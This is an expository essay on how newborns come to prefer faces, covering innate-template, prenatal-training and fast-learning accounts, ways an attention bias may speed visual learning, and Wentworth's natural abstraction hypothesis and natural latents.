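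The same laboratory has since found that the adult colliculus does more than direct gaze. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, silenced the colliculus while recording from a face-selective patch of cortex. The cortical neurons became less selective for faces, mainly in the affected part of the visual field and 70 to 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The pictures were five degrees away from where the monkey was looking, so the effect didn't depend on the monkey turning to look at the face. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, reported that one group of collicular neurons responded early to threatening expressions and another responded later to fearful ones. A template of three blobs could not distinguish expressions, so the adult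 colliculus must have more information about faces than Conspec requires.

The evidence for an unlearned detector is better in birds. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded from neurons in a forebrain area of young chicks that had never seen a face. The neurons responded strongly to the face-like pattern and much less to inverted or asymmetrical versions. The signal may have started in a deeper structure, and the recordings don't show whether genes wired the neurons directly or something trained them before the chicks saw anything.

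### Practice before birth

The visual system is active well before it has anything to see. Waves of spontaneous firing cross the retina. During REM sleep, which seems to take up much of a fetus's time, bursts of activity called PGO waves (for pons, geniculate and occipital cortex) travel from the brainstem to the visual cortex. Bednar and Miikkulainen proposed that some of this activity might have the rough layout of a face. The visual cortex could then learn to detect faces before seeing one, and the genes would only have to specify the pattern generator. This is one way the cortex could respond to faces at birth even if, as Byrnes holds, it learns from scratch.

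They tested the idea in a simulation with about 408,000 units arranged in sheets. One sheet represents the retina and another the pattern generator. Signals from either sheet pass through a relay, whose incoming connections are fixed, to a sheet representing V1 and then to a face area. Each unit in the face area receives signals from a region large enough to cover a face at close range. The connections into V1 and the face area start out random.

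Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a pattern on the generator sheet, and the relay units respond to its edges.
2. Each cortical unit adds up its inputs. Units excite their close neighbours and inhibit more distant ones until the activity settles into a few small patches.
3. Each connection then changes strength according to the rule

new w = (w + αyx) / Σ(w + αyx)

Here w is the old strength, x is the activity of the sending unit, y is the activity of the receiving unit and α is the learning rate. The sum runs over all the receiving unit's connections of the same type. Connections between units that are active together become stronger, and because the total is fixed, the others become weaker.

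For the first 10,000 steps, the generator produced about eleven discs at random positions, each slightly lighter or darker than the background. By the end, the V1 units responded to edges at particular angles and formed a map like those in animals. Bednar and Miikkulainen then froze V1 and trained the face area for another 10,000 steps. For this stage, the generator produced two triangles, each made of three dark dots, placed at random and tilted only a few degrees from upright.

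At first, units in the face area responded to anything in their part of the view. After training, each unit responded to three dots in the right arrangement at its own position. Bednar and Miikkulainen also raised the units' threshold, so that only a close match would activate them and any activity could count as a detected face. All of this happened before the model received any image through its retina.

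They next gave it the schematic patterns from earlier newborn experiments. A pattern that activated the face area counted as preferred to one that didn't, unless the other produced far more activity in V1 than usual. If both or neither activated the face area, the pattern with the stronger response counted as preferred. With this rule, the model matched every significant preference that the newborns had shown, including one for a checkerboard over a face. The checkerboard counted as preferred because it produced about two and a half times as much V1 activity as the next strongest pattern in its set. The checkerboard match is somewhat less impressive than the others, because the exception in the rule matters only for that pattern.

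The model responded more to three upright blobs without an outline than to the same blobs inverted, but newborns one to six days old showed no preference. Bednar and Miikkulainen suggest that these infants had already learned to expect an outline, and they predict that younger ones would prefer the upright blobs.

When tested on photographs, the face area responded to 137 of 150 pictures of men's faces (91%) and to 15 of 348 presentations of natural scenes (4.3%). In 132 of the face pictures, it responded at the centre of the face. So a detector trained only on dots can find real faces. But the faces were all about the right size and had blank backgrounds, and the two sets of pictures were not closely matched. The detector also responded to dog and monkey faces and often missed faces whose features were partly hidden by hair or glasses.

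Practice before birth has an advantage over a fixed template because it automatically produces connections that genes could hardly specify in advance. Each unit in the trained face area was connected to particular patches of the V1 map, which had itself formed through learning. The same units could also keep learning after birth. In preliminary simulations, training on real faces weakened the response to schematic ones, which would explain the decline after one month without requiring a second system.

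The model's main weakness is that researchers knew the timing of the activity that PGO waves produce, but nobody had measured its shape. Bednar and Miikkulainen chose three dots because of Morton and Johnson's experiments, so the model shows what such patterns could do if they existed. In separate work, Bednar compared nine training patterns and found that three dots gave the best match to the newborn data. Any pattern about as large as a face made the model somewhat selective for real faces, but patterns that matched only a single feature, such as the size of the eyes, did not.

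The model also predicts that newborns will prefer three dots arranged as a face to the same dots with both "eyes" moved to one side. The experiments that Simion and Di Giorgio review come close to testing this, and in them newborns preferred the blobs scattered in the upper half. This result is also a problem for Conspec, because both theories assume a detector tuned to the triangle.

### Learning in the first minutes

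Most researchers had assumed that newborns had too little time to learn their preference for faces. Butko, Fasel and Movellan tested that assumption in *Learning about Humans During the First 6 Minutes of Life*, using a robot that looked like a baby. The robot had no information about what people look like, but it had a program that detected contingencies in sound, meaning sounds that depend on other events, as a person's reply does.

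Members of the laboratory interacted with the robot from time to time. Its camera took 30 pictures a second, and the sound program labelled each picture according to whether it was detecting a contingency at that moment. A second program then looked for visual features that distinguished the two groups of pictures.

The labels were unreliable, but a person appeared in 70% of the pictures labelled as contingent and only 5% of the others, a 14-fold difference. People could be anywhere in the picture, and sometimes only part of the body was visible. Butko and colleagues point out that the method needs only a signal that indicates a person's presence better than chance, and that being touched or moved might also provide one.

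After less than six minutes of interaction (fewer than 10,800 pictures at that frame rate), the robot could locate people in new images. It also preferred drawings of faces to drawings of other things, although it had never seen a drawn face. The researchers conclude that experiments usually taken as evidence of innate knowledge may instead be evidence of fast learning.

The timing is just about possible. Goren's newborns had a median age of nine minutes, and Bednar and Miikkulainen cite a 1993 report by Walton and Bower that newborns form "prototypes" in less than a minute. But the robot shows that a learning program can extract a face preference from a few minutes of input, not that newborns have such a program or hear enough replies while looking at faces in the delivery room.

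Rosa Salva and colleagues claim that the preference doesn't come from rapid early learning. Chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face also showed it, which is strong evidence for the claim in those species. Human infants could be different, but then fast learning would have given them much the same preference that chicks and tortoises have without learning.

### What "innate" means in each case

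Morton and Johnson call an ability innate if it arises without specific input from the environment after birth. They don't mean that genes alone determine it. By this definition, a preference produced by Conspec is innate, and so is one produced by Bednar and Miikkulainen's generator, even though the infant would have learned the second from the brain's own activity instead of from the world.

The robot's preference isn't innate by this definition, because the robot has to see people to acquire it. The robot starts with a tendency to treat contingent sounds as informative and a way of learning from them. However, Morton and Johnson also say that an innate mechanism may depend on what every member of the species encounters, but not on one individual's circumstances. Nearly every newborn meets a responsive person within minutes. By that part of the definition, even a preference learned in six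 minutes could count as innate, so it is clearer to ask what information about faces the infant has before seeing one. With Conspec, that information is in the wiring, and with the generator, it is in the training patterns and the connections they have already shaped. In Butko and colleagues' account, the infant has no such information.

### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct test of fast learning would compare infants before and after their first few minutes with people. If Butko and colleagues are right, infants should show no preference for faces at first, and an infant whose early social contact was paired with some other visible object should begin to prefer that object. A delay alone wouldn't show that the preference was learned, since chicks develop theirs hours after general stimulation that teaches them nothing about heads.

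Newborns who spend their first weeks in hospital seeing only masked faces offer a less artificial comparison. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a review written during the COVID-19 pandemic, predicts that Conspec will still direct these infants to faces, because a mask leaves the contrast around the eyes visible, but that the unusual input might impair Conlern. If newborns learn the preference from the faces they see, infants who have seen only masked faces should have no particular reason to prefer a pattern with a mouth.

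A fixed template and practice before birth would both give the newborn a detector for three blobs, so neither comparison could tell them apart. Finding out whether the detector is in the colliculus or the cortex wouldn't help either. Brain-wave recordings suggest that newborns' responses to face-like patterns come partly from the cortex, but Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that the cortex might only be receiving signals from deeper structures. Bednar and Miikkulainen note that spontaneous activity also seems to organise subcortical regions, so their mechanism could work there too. They recommend testing how the detector forms rather than where it is.

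Researchers could test whether spontaneous activity produces the face preference by imaging that activity in developing animals and checking whether any of it has the layout of a face. Blocking the activity would be a weaker test, because a genetically specified circuit might also need it to develop normally. If researchers could instead change the shape of the patterns, an animal that learned its preference from them should be born preferring the new pattern, while an animal with a fixed template should still prefer faces.

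## How a bias in attention can speed learning

The newborn's preference may come from a fixed circuit, from practice before birth or from a few minutes of fast learning, but in each case the infant looks at faces more often than it otherwise would. This could help the rest of its brain learn in four ways. The infant gets more examples of faces. The examples are cleaner, because a face it has turned towards is near the centre of its view with less clutter around it. The turn can act as a rough label, since whatever the infant has just turned towards is probably a face. The faces also come early, which may be a helpful order for learning. Researchers have evidence on all four, but most of it comes from experiments with toys and hands.

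### More examples

Suppose, for illustration, that faces fill 5% of an infant's glimpses without a bias and 25% with one. To collect 1,000 views of faces, an infant without the bias needs 20,000 glimpses (1,000 / 0.05), while an infant with it needs 4,000 (1,000 / 0.25). The bias also reduces the share of glimpses left for everything else from 95% to 75%, so collecting the same number of views of other things takes about 1.27 times as many glimpses (0.95 / 0.75).

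In many simple learning problems, error after n examples is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose this holds here, and that after 20,000 glimpses the infant without the bias makes errors on 20% of faces and 10% of other things.

| After 20,000 glimpses | Without the bias | With the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of faces | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Views of other things | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| Error on faces | 20% | 8.9% |
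| Error on other things | 10% | 11.3% |

Error on faces falls by a factor of √5, about 2.2, while error on everything else rises by an eighth. The gain is this much larger than the loss only because faces were rare to begin with. If faces already filled half of the infant's glimpses, even a perfect bias could only double the number of face views.

The infant with the bias always needs a fifth as many glimpses to reach a given level of accuracy on faces, whatever the shape of the learning curve. But its lead in accuracy shrinks. After two million glimpses, the error rate on faces would be 2% without the bias and 0.9% with it, a gap of about one percentage point, down from eleven. If the bias provided only extra examples, it would make learning faster without changing what the infant eventually learned.

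The 5% is close to the share of children's looking that goes to faces. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* cites eye-tracking studies that put this share at only 2% to 12%, although those children presumably already had the bias. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) found that the youngest infants had faces in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour, or 25% of the time. But that study used head cameras, which record what is in front of an infant, not where the infant is looking, and adults often put their faces in front of babies. The bias may therefore contribute much less than a fivefold increase.

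The calculation also treats every view as a new example. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, report that three people account for about 80% of the faces an infant sees in its first year. About 4,000 of the 5,000 face views in the table would then be of the same three people, and would teach the infant less about how faces vary than views of 4,000 strangers. Smith and Slone think the repetition could still be useful. By seeing a few things under many conditions, an infant may learn how appearance changes with angle and distance, which could later help it recognise new things from very few examples.

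A real bias also draws the infant's attention to things that aren't faces. *Using innate visual biases to guide face learning in natural scenes* (Balas, 2010) tested two computer models of newborns' preference for faces on cluttered natural scenes. One looked for three dots arranged as a face, and the other combined generic preferences for high contrast, horizontal symmetry and a difference in brightness between top and bottom. Both were good at locating faces, but the generic model was more selective.

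A less selective bias wastes more of the infant's time. To raise faces from 5% to 25% of glimpses, a bias that lands on a face 90% of the time has to direct about 24% of all glimpses, while one that lands on a face 45% of the time has to direct half of them. Balas measured how well the models found faces, not how fast anything learned from them. Even so, his result makes it harder to argue that an infant would need a face template to find plenty of faces.

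### Cleaner examples

A photograph of a living room with a face in it is a poor example for learning about faces, because most of the picture is furniture. An infant in that room who looks straight at the face sees it at the centre of view, where vision is sharpest, and most of the furniture at the blurry edges.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, studied how toddlers' gaze affects learning about toys. They fitted 38 toddlers and their caregivers with head cameras and eye trackers, and each pair played with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. From each video frame, the researchers cut out a square, about 14 degrees across, around the point where the wearer was looking. They used these squares to train networks from random weights, without labels, to give similar representations to images recorded close together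 in time. They then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the toys from the learned representations.

The classifier was right 86.3% of the time when the network had trained on squares around the toddlers' gaze. Accuracy was 78.4% when the network had trained on the entire camera view, which most earlier studies had used. It was lower still, at 73.6%, with squares of the same size as those around the gaze but at random places in the frame.

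Much of the benefit came from the narrower view itself. When the researchers always cut the square from the middle of the frame, accuracy was 83.8%, so the narrower view accounts for 5.4 of the 7.9 points gained over the whole frame, and following the eyes accounts for the other 2.5. Toddlers seem to do a lot of the work of centring toys in their view by turning their heads and holding the toys in front of them. The test images also somewhat favoured the gaze-trained networks, because those images also showed toys that people were looking at.

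The researchers also trained networks on single recordings, and on average toddlers' recordings produced better representations than adults'. Toddlers looked for longer at a toy they were holding, and recordings with longer looks tended to give better results. A toddler turning a toy in its hands sees many sides of the same object in a few seconds, which is what this kind of network needs. The youngest toddler was a year old, so the experiment can't show how much a newborn's cruder looking would help.

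Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, using about 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people. Only 45 hours included eye tracking, so a separate model predicted where the wearer was looking in the rest. Training on the area around the gaze raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 50.6%. The gains were larger for identifying cat and dog breeds (34.9% to 47.6%) and particular objects against changing backgrounds (25.9% to 30.4%).

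Their networks came to rely more on the object and less on the background. But backgrounds carry information too, so a learner that looks closely at objects or faces learns less about the places where it finds them. The narrower the researchers made the view, the worse the networks became at recognising scenes such as kitchens or beaches. Accuracy also fell slightly on two easy tests with ten categories each.

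Infants' views also seem to be better training material than adults'. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) trained a network to connect spoken names with objects, using video from either the infant's viewpoint or the parent's. After 200 naming events, the network identified 16.1% of objects correctly with the infants' video and 8.3% with the parents'. More data kept improving its accuracy with the infants' video but stopped helping with the parents'.

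Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, describe earlier work by Bambach and colleagues that suggests why. Objects were larger and easier to separate from the background in toddlers' images than in adults' images of the same room. Most of a toddler's images of an object closely resembled each other, but the few unusual ones covered a wider range of views than the adults' did.

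Infants' early views of faces are clean in the same way. Smith and Slone describe the faces as usually within two feet of the camera, with both eyes visible. An infant of that age can't bring a face close and hold it still, so the caregiver must be responsible for much of how clean these views are.

### A rough label

If a crude brain circuit responds to faces, its activity can tag the current image as a probable face, and the cortex can learn what the tagged images have in common. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) showed that this works for hands, which are small, change shape constantly and are very hard for a computer to find.

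Their label is the "mover" event, in which a moving part of the image touches a stationary part and the stationary part then moves or changes. Harari (2012), in *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, gives the details:

1. The program divides each video frame into square cells, 30 pixels on a side, and stores how each cell looks when nothing is moving.
2. It watches for motion that flows into a cell and then out of it.
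3. If the cell becomes still again but looks different, the program records a mover event. For example, a hand may have reached into the cell and taken a toy bear.
4. The program follows whatever left the cell for up to two seconds and saves pictures of it as probable hands.

These steps don't refer to fingers, skin or arms. In 15 minutes of video, actors picked up or put down an object 128 times, and the program detected 116 of these actions (90.6%). It also made 124 false detections, so slightly fewer than half of its detections were right. In a later comparison on other videos, 64.7% of the pictures it collected showed hands. When Harari instead collected the fastest-moving parts of the image, 16.8% showed hands, and when he collected the most visually conspicuous parts, only 0.48% did.

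A label that is wrong a third of the time costs less than one might expect. Imagine a learner that averages the tagged pictures and subtracts the average of the untagged ones. If a share q of the tagged pictures and a share p of the untagged pictures show hands, the difference between the averages is (q − p) times what perfect labels would give. To see it equally clearly through the same amount of noise, the learner needs about

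1 / (q − p)²

times as many pictures. If none of the untagged pictures show hands, this comes to about 2.4 times as many for mover events and about 35 times as many for fast motion. With the unreliable labels of Butko and colleagues' baby-like robot, it is also about 2.4.

This estimate assumes that the mistakes are random, and they often aren't. In Harari's first test, 73 of the 124 false alarms were on other parts of the actor's body. A learner given many such pictures would start to count forearms as hands, and more of the same data wouldn't correct the error.

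The first examples mostly showed hands grasping things, so Ullman and colleagues trained two detectors to learn from a wider range. One learned what hands look like, and the other learned where they are relative to the arms and shoulders. If the second found a hand in an unfamiliar shape at the end of an arm in a familiar position, the first could learn the new shape. This then helped the second learn new arm positions. Within a few rounds, the system did almost as well as one trained on the same data with correct labels. A detector trained on a person's view of their own hands did worse and failed to recognise other people's hands handling objects.

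The researchers then used the same events to teach the system to detect where people are looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at the start of each mover event the program saved a picture of the actor's face and the direction from the face to the point of contact. It learned from these pairs to estimate gaze direction in new pictures. Slides from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describe a test on 700 images of eight people in which the system never trained on the person it was tested on. Ullman and colleagues report that the system came close to the accuracy of human adults.

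The gaze system has to find the face first, and the researchers gave it a ready-made face detector for this. An infant starts to follow other people's gaze at three to six months, so it would need some way of finding faces by then. A bias toward faces could therefore speed up learning about something other than faces, because it lets the infant use a second rough label that would otherwise be useless. (Such labels might also guide what an infant comes to want, and not only what it can recognise.)

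Ullman and colleagues conclude that innate "proto concepts" can guide a learner to things that don't stand out statistically, such as hands. The comparison with other cues supports this for the methods they tried. The experiment shows that a good label makes hands much easier to learn, but the methods predate today's self-supervised networks, so it is still unclear from this work whether a modern network could learn hands without one.

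### From faces to hands

During their first two years, infants come to see fewer faces and more hands. Jayaraman and colleagues' recordings covered 22 infants and more than 72,000 images. The oldest infants, at about 11 months, had faces in view for five minutes of every waking hour, a third as long as the youngest. In *From faces to hands*, Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016) analysed 143 hours of video from 34 infants between one month and two years old, and found that faces were frequent at first and hands became frequent later. According to Smith and Slone, more than 85% of the images with hands show them touching an object.

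One explanation is that people are in front of younger infants more often, which *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?* calls the people-input hypothesis. Smith and Slone report evidence against it, finding that people appear in the images as often for two-year-olds as for newborns, but that different parts of them are visible. *What have we learned about infant visual attention* connects the change with posture and movement. A young infant is often held close to someone's face, while an older one can sit up, crawl and reach for what other people are holding. The change may also depend on what the infant is doing, because *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* finds no steady decline in faces during play.

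Infants don't lose interest in faces over this period. Hunter, Kiat and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Infant Fixations to Adult Cortical Activation Patterns*, cite experiments in which older infants were more likely than younger ones to look at the faces in a crowded display. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* describes an experiment in which children aged 3 to 30 months looked more at hands that were doing something complicated, an effect that grew with age. So a strong early preference for faces can't be the only reason young infants see so many of them. Infants' weak muscles and the adults who hold them close also contribute.

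Smith and Slone suspect that the order of an infant's visual experiences matters. The visual cortex, like a deep network, works in layers, and the same lower layers process every object an infant sees. If early experience tunes those layers mostly on close-up faces, that tuning will affect how the infant later learns about cups and dogs. They acknowledge that the effect could be harmful as well as helpful.

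Sheybani and colleagues tested the order directly. They took about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three age groups (2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months) and trained networks to fill in hidden parts of short clips. They first trained separate networks on different sets of video. The one that saw only the youngest infants' video did best on all three tests, which required recognising activities in YouTube videos, simple actions with everyday objects, and how toys were turning or moving. It also did better than a network trained on video from adults.

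They then trained networks on all three age groups in sequence. Going from youngest to oldest worked better than going from oldest to youngest or mixing the ages at random, and two other training methods gave similar results. Many machine-learning researchers would expect a weaker effect, since they disagree about whether order matters much in ordinary supervised training. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, a conference abstract, also reports better recognition of objects and depth when training begins with infant-like visual input.

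The benefit may have little to do with faces, however. Sheybani and colleagues attribute it to the slowness and simplicity of what the youngest infants see. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes these early scenes as often dominated by faces, ceilings and other large, stable things, and a ceiling is at least as slow and simple as a face. Experiments with newly hatched chicks also suggest that slowness matters. Smith and Slone describe chicks that had seen only one object and could recognise it from new angles, as long as it had moved slowly and smoothly.

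An infant can get slow, simple input by looking at a nearby face for a long time, so the bias could still contribute. To find out whether the faces themselves matter, researchers could cover them in the youngest infants' video, leave the speed of the scenes unchanged and retrain the networks. Even then, the video would partly reflect where the infants chose to turn their heads.

### Children who look less at faces

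If looking at faces speeds up learning, infants who look at them less should learn more slowly about faces and perhaps about people. Much of the evidence comes from research on autism. *Face processing in animal models* (Sgadò, Pross and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which newborns with a higher likelihood of autism responded less than others to face-like patterns.

Two explanations treat reduced looking at faces as part of the cause of differences in a child's social development. In one, the infant has less social motivation, so it pays less attention to people and misses opportunities to learn about them. In the other, the fast pathway through the superior colliculus and nearby structures works differently from the start, so the infant turns to faces less often and the cortex has fewer faces to learn from. Reduced looking could also be only an early sign of some other difference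 that would have affected the child's social development anyway.

Neuroscience News' *Born to Connect* describes a study in which Katarzyna Chawarska and colleagues at Yale scanned 73 newborns, some with a family history of autism, and measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. At four months, they tracked the eyes of 37 of these infants. Those with stronger connections in a pathway on the right side of the brain that processes faces, gaze and speech tended to look more at faces (r = 0.456). Infants who looked more at faces at four months tended to have fewer social concerns at 18 months (r = −0.358).

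These correlations correspond to about 21% and 13% of the variation between infants. With 37 infants, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.68, and only one of four pathways showed the relationship. The evidence for the second is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.010 suggests, since a simple correlation of that size in a group of about 33 would give a p-value of about 0.04.

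The two correlations also don't establish a link between the newborn brain and the toddler's behaviour. If looking at faces were the only link between early connectivity and later social concerns, their correlation would be about 0.456 × −0.358, or −0.16. Researchers would need close to 300 infants to reliably detect a correlation that weak.

Even in a much larger study, correlations wouldn't show that looking at faces affected later social behaviour. Genes that affect brain connections could influence both. An infant who finds people hard to deal with might look at them less. Parents also vary in how often they bring their faces close, and infants with more responsive parents might both look more and develop faster. The scans also didn't show the brain before experience, because the Yale infants were on average about four weeks past the usual due date, old enough to have seen a lot of faces.

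In animal experiments, researchers can change a cause instead of only observing it. Sgadò and colleagues describe chicks exposed to valproic acid, a drug that raises the likelihood of autism in humans. The drug weakened the chicks' preference for face-like patterns, and young macaques exposed to it paid more attention than their siblings to things other than macaques. But valproic acid disrupts the activity of many genes, so any later social difficulties in these animals could have arisen without the change in attention. To isolate the effect of looking at faces, an experimenter would have to change how often otherwise similar animals see them, without directly altering the animals' brains.

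## What it means to call "face" a natural abstraction

If an innate bias towards faces only speeds up learning, an infant without it should still end up with the concept of a face. Something about the world, rather than about infants, would have to lead learners to that concept. John Wentworth, who studies AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has proposed that most everyday concepts arise this way. He wanted to know whether an AI system would divide the world into the things people care about, but the same question applies to any two learners.

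### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth set out the hypothesis as three claims, which he calls abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a compact summary captures everything that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, an observer predicting what a person across the room will do next should know that a face is there, which way it is pointing and perhaps its expression, but can ignore the pores.

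Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many different kinds of learners will find roughly the same summaries. Any of the three claims could be false without the others being false. For example, there might be compact summaries of the world that no human language has words for, or human concepts might be good summaries that other learners never use.

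Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He proposed simulating physical systems in detail, calculating what information reaches their distant parts, and checking whether it matches anything people recognise. To test convergence, he would train learners in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside them. In 2021, he wrote that the tools for this didn't exist yet, and most of his published work since then has been on the mathematics.

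### Natural latents

A latent variable is something a learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. Suppose a picture has a left half X₁ and a right half X₂, and call the latent Λ (the Greek capital lambda). The first condition is mediation:

P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | Λ = λ) × P(X₂ = x₂ | Λ = λ)

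P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The lowercase letters are particular values, so x₁ and x₂ are two half-pictures and λ is one value of the latent Λ. If the equation is true for all values, a viewer who already knows Λ learns nothing about one half by looking at the other.

The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are rules for working out the latent from one half. Either half is enough by itself.

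A latent that meets both conditions contains all the information the two parts share and nothing else. Temperature is the standard example. Two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so a thermometer in either region can measure it. Once the temperature is known, the positions of the molecules in one region give no information about those in the other.

Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory allows small errors:

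I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med and H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε_red, for j = 1 and j = 2

H(Λ | Xⱼ) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the latent that remains after seeing part j. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that one part still reveals about the other once the latent is known. The two ε terms are the largest errors allowed for mediation and redundancy.

Some systems have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The tosses are independent given the bias, but one toss isn't enough to estimate it. With 1,000 tosses split into two batches of 500, either batch gives a good estimate, so the bias becomes a natural latent. Whether a system has a natural latent can therefore depend on how large its parts are, which will matter for faces.

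### Two learners with different models

Two theories can make the same predictions about every possible observation and still have completely different internal structures, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

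Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. They also assume that each learner's latent satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice can work out her latent from either half alone, its value is part of what the halves share, so Bob's latent contains it. For the converse, Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, because once the left half is known, the right half can't reveal anything more about it. He can use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of each only if she can work it out from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

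In the approximate version, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin tossed in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails, and Bob's is the coin's bias. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

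The pipe argument requires Alice's latent to satisfy redundancy, but only Bob's has to satisfy mediation. The guarantee therefore covers a concept that Alice can read from each part, even if that concept leaves out much of what the parts share.

But the guarantee covers only what information a latent contains. If a learner stored the left half of every picture, someone could work out from its latent whether there was a face, but few people would say that the learner had the concept. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for expecting more. A natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, so learners with limited capacity should tend to use it. It is also the most informative variable that every part reveals, so it suits learners that have only partial views. Wentworth and Lorell cite babies who learn words from a few examples, and the similar representations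 in different neural networks (the "Platonic representation hypothesis"), as evidence that convergence happens in practice.

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work, including *Natural Latents: The Math*, used a weaker "stochastic" kind of natural latent. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Temperature is a stochastic natural latent if an observer who has seen either the mirror or the skin has little more to learn about the temperature from the other, even though neither reveals its exact value. A person's mood could be related to their smile and tone of voice in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also one that the parts do reveal, such as whether the room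 is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs. Their 2025 proof had an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Patches of a face

Suppose half of a learner's pictures show a face that fills the frame. Seeing half of the face is enough to tell that it is a face, so "a face is present" nearly meets the redundancy condition.

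"A face is present" fails the mediation condition. Even if a viewer knows that the picture shows a face, a brown left eye still makes a brown right eye more likely, and a shadow on one cheek indicates where the lamp is. A latent that made the two halves of the face independent would have to include eye colour, skin tone, age, expression, lighting and head angle. This longer description is the real candidate for a natural latent, and "a face is present" is only one of the facts that follow from it.

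By the pipe argument, redundancy could still be enough if the halves are reliable. If 50% of pictures contain a face, a learner that hasn't looked at a picture has one bit of uncertainty about whether it contains one. If the learner can tell correctly from either half alone 99% of the time, seeing one half leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty. Knowing a latent that fully mediates between the halves then leaves at most 0.16 bits. At 90% accuracy, these figures rise to 0.47 and 0.94 bits, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

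Small patches make this worse, because a square centimetre of cheek looks much like a square centimetre of forearm. *The Math* uses a weaker redundancy condition that suits small patches better. A learner must be able to recover the latent when any one part is ignored, but doesn't need to be able to recover it from each part alone. For example, a photographed face is still obviously a face with one small patch covered. But the error bound grows with the number of parts, so a few large parts usually give a stronger guarantee.

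The schematic pattern that attracts newborns is much less redundant than a real face. If three dark blobs could appear in any arrangement, one blob wouldn't reveal whether the other two completed a face. A real face has skin, hair, a nose and two detailed eyes, and most of these alone would be enough to identify it. If newborns do have a detector for three blobs, the pattern it responds to in a nursery usually belongs to a real face, which is highly redundant.

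*The Concepts* also applies the theory to whole categories, with dogs as the example. The answer to "Is this a dog?" is a latent over the features of one animal, since you could work it out from the animal's face, fur, bark or genome alone. The answer to "What are dogs like?" is a latent over large random groups of dogs, since you would reach about the same answer from any such group. The same two questions apply to faces.

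The definition looks circular, because a learner has to know which things are faces to find out what faces are like, and has to know what faces are like to tell which things are faces. Clustering programs start from a guess and alternate between the two questions until the answers stop changing. One commenter objected that a learner who knows which features to compare must already have some idea of the category. The reply was that the choice of features matters little if most sets of features produce the same clusters.

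But these programs can settle on different answers depending on where they start. *The Concepts* acknowledges this, and adds that there are usually few possible answers and that most clusters match from one run to the next. An innate bias could act as the starting guess. So even if Wentworth is right, the bias might affect which of a few possible concepts a learner ends up with.

### Natural given the world, the data or the creature's needs

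People can mean three things when they call a concept natural. It is natural given the world if things have the compact structure it describes, whether or not anyone observes them. It is natural given a particular learner's data if that structure appears in the data. It is natural given a creature's needs if the creature benefits from making the distinction. An attentional bias can change the data a learner receives without changing the world.

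"A face is present" is a natural abstraction in the first two senses for almost any infant, because heads are solid objects whose parts stay together, and adults often put their faces in front of babies.

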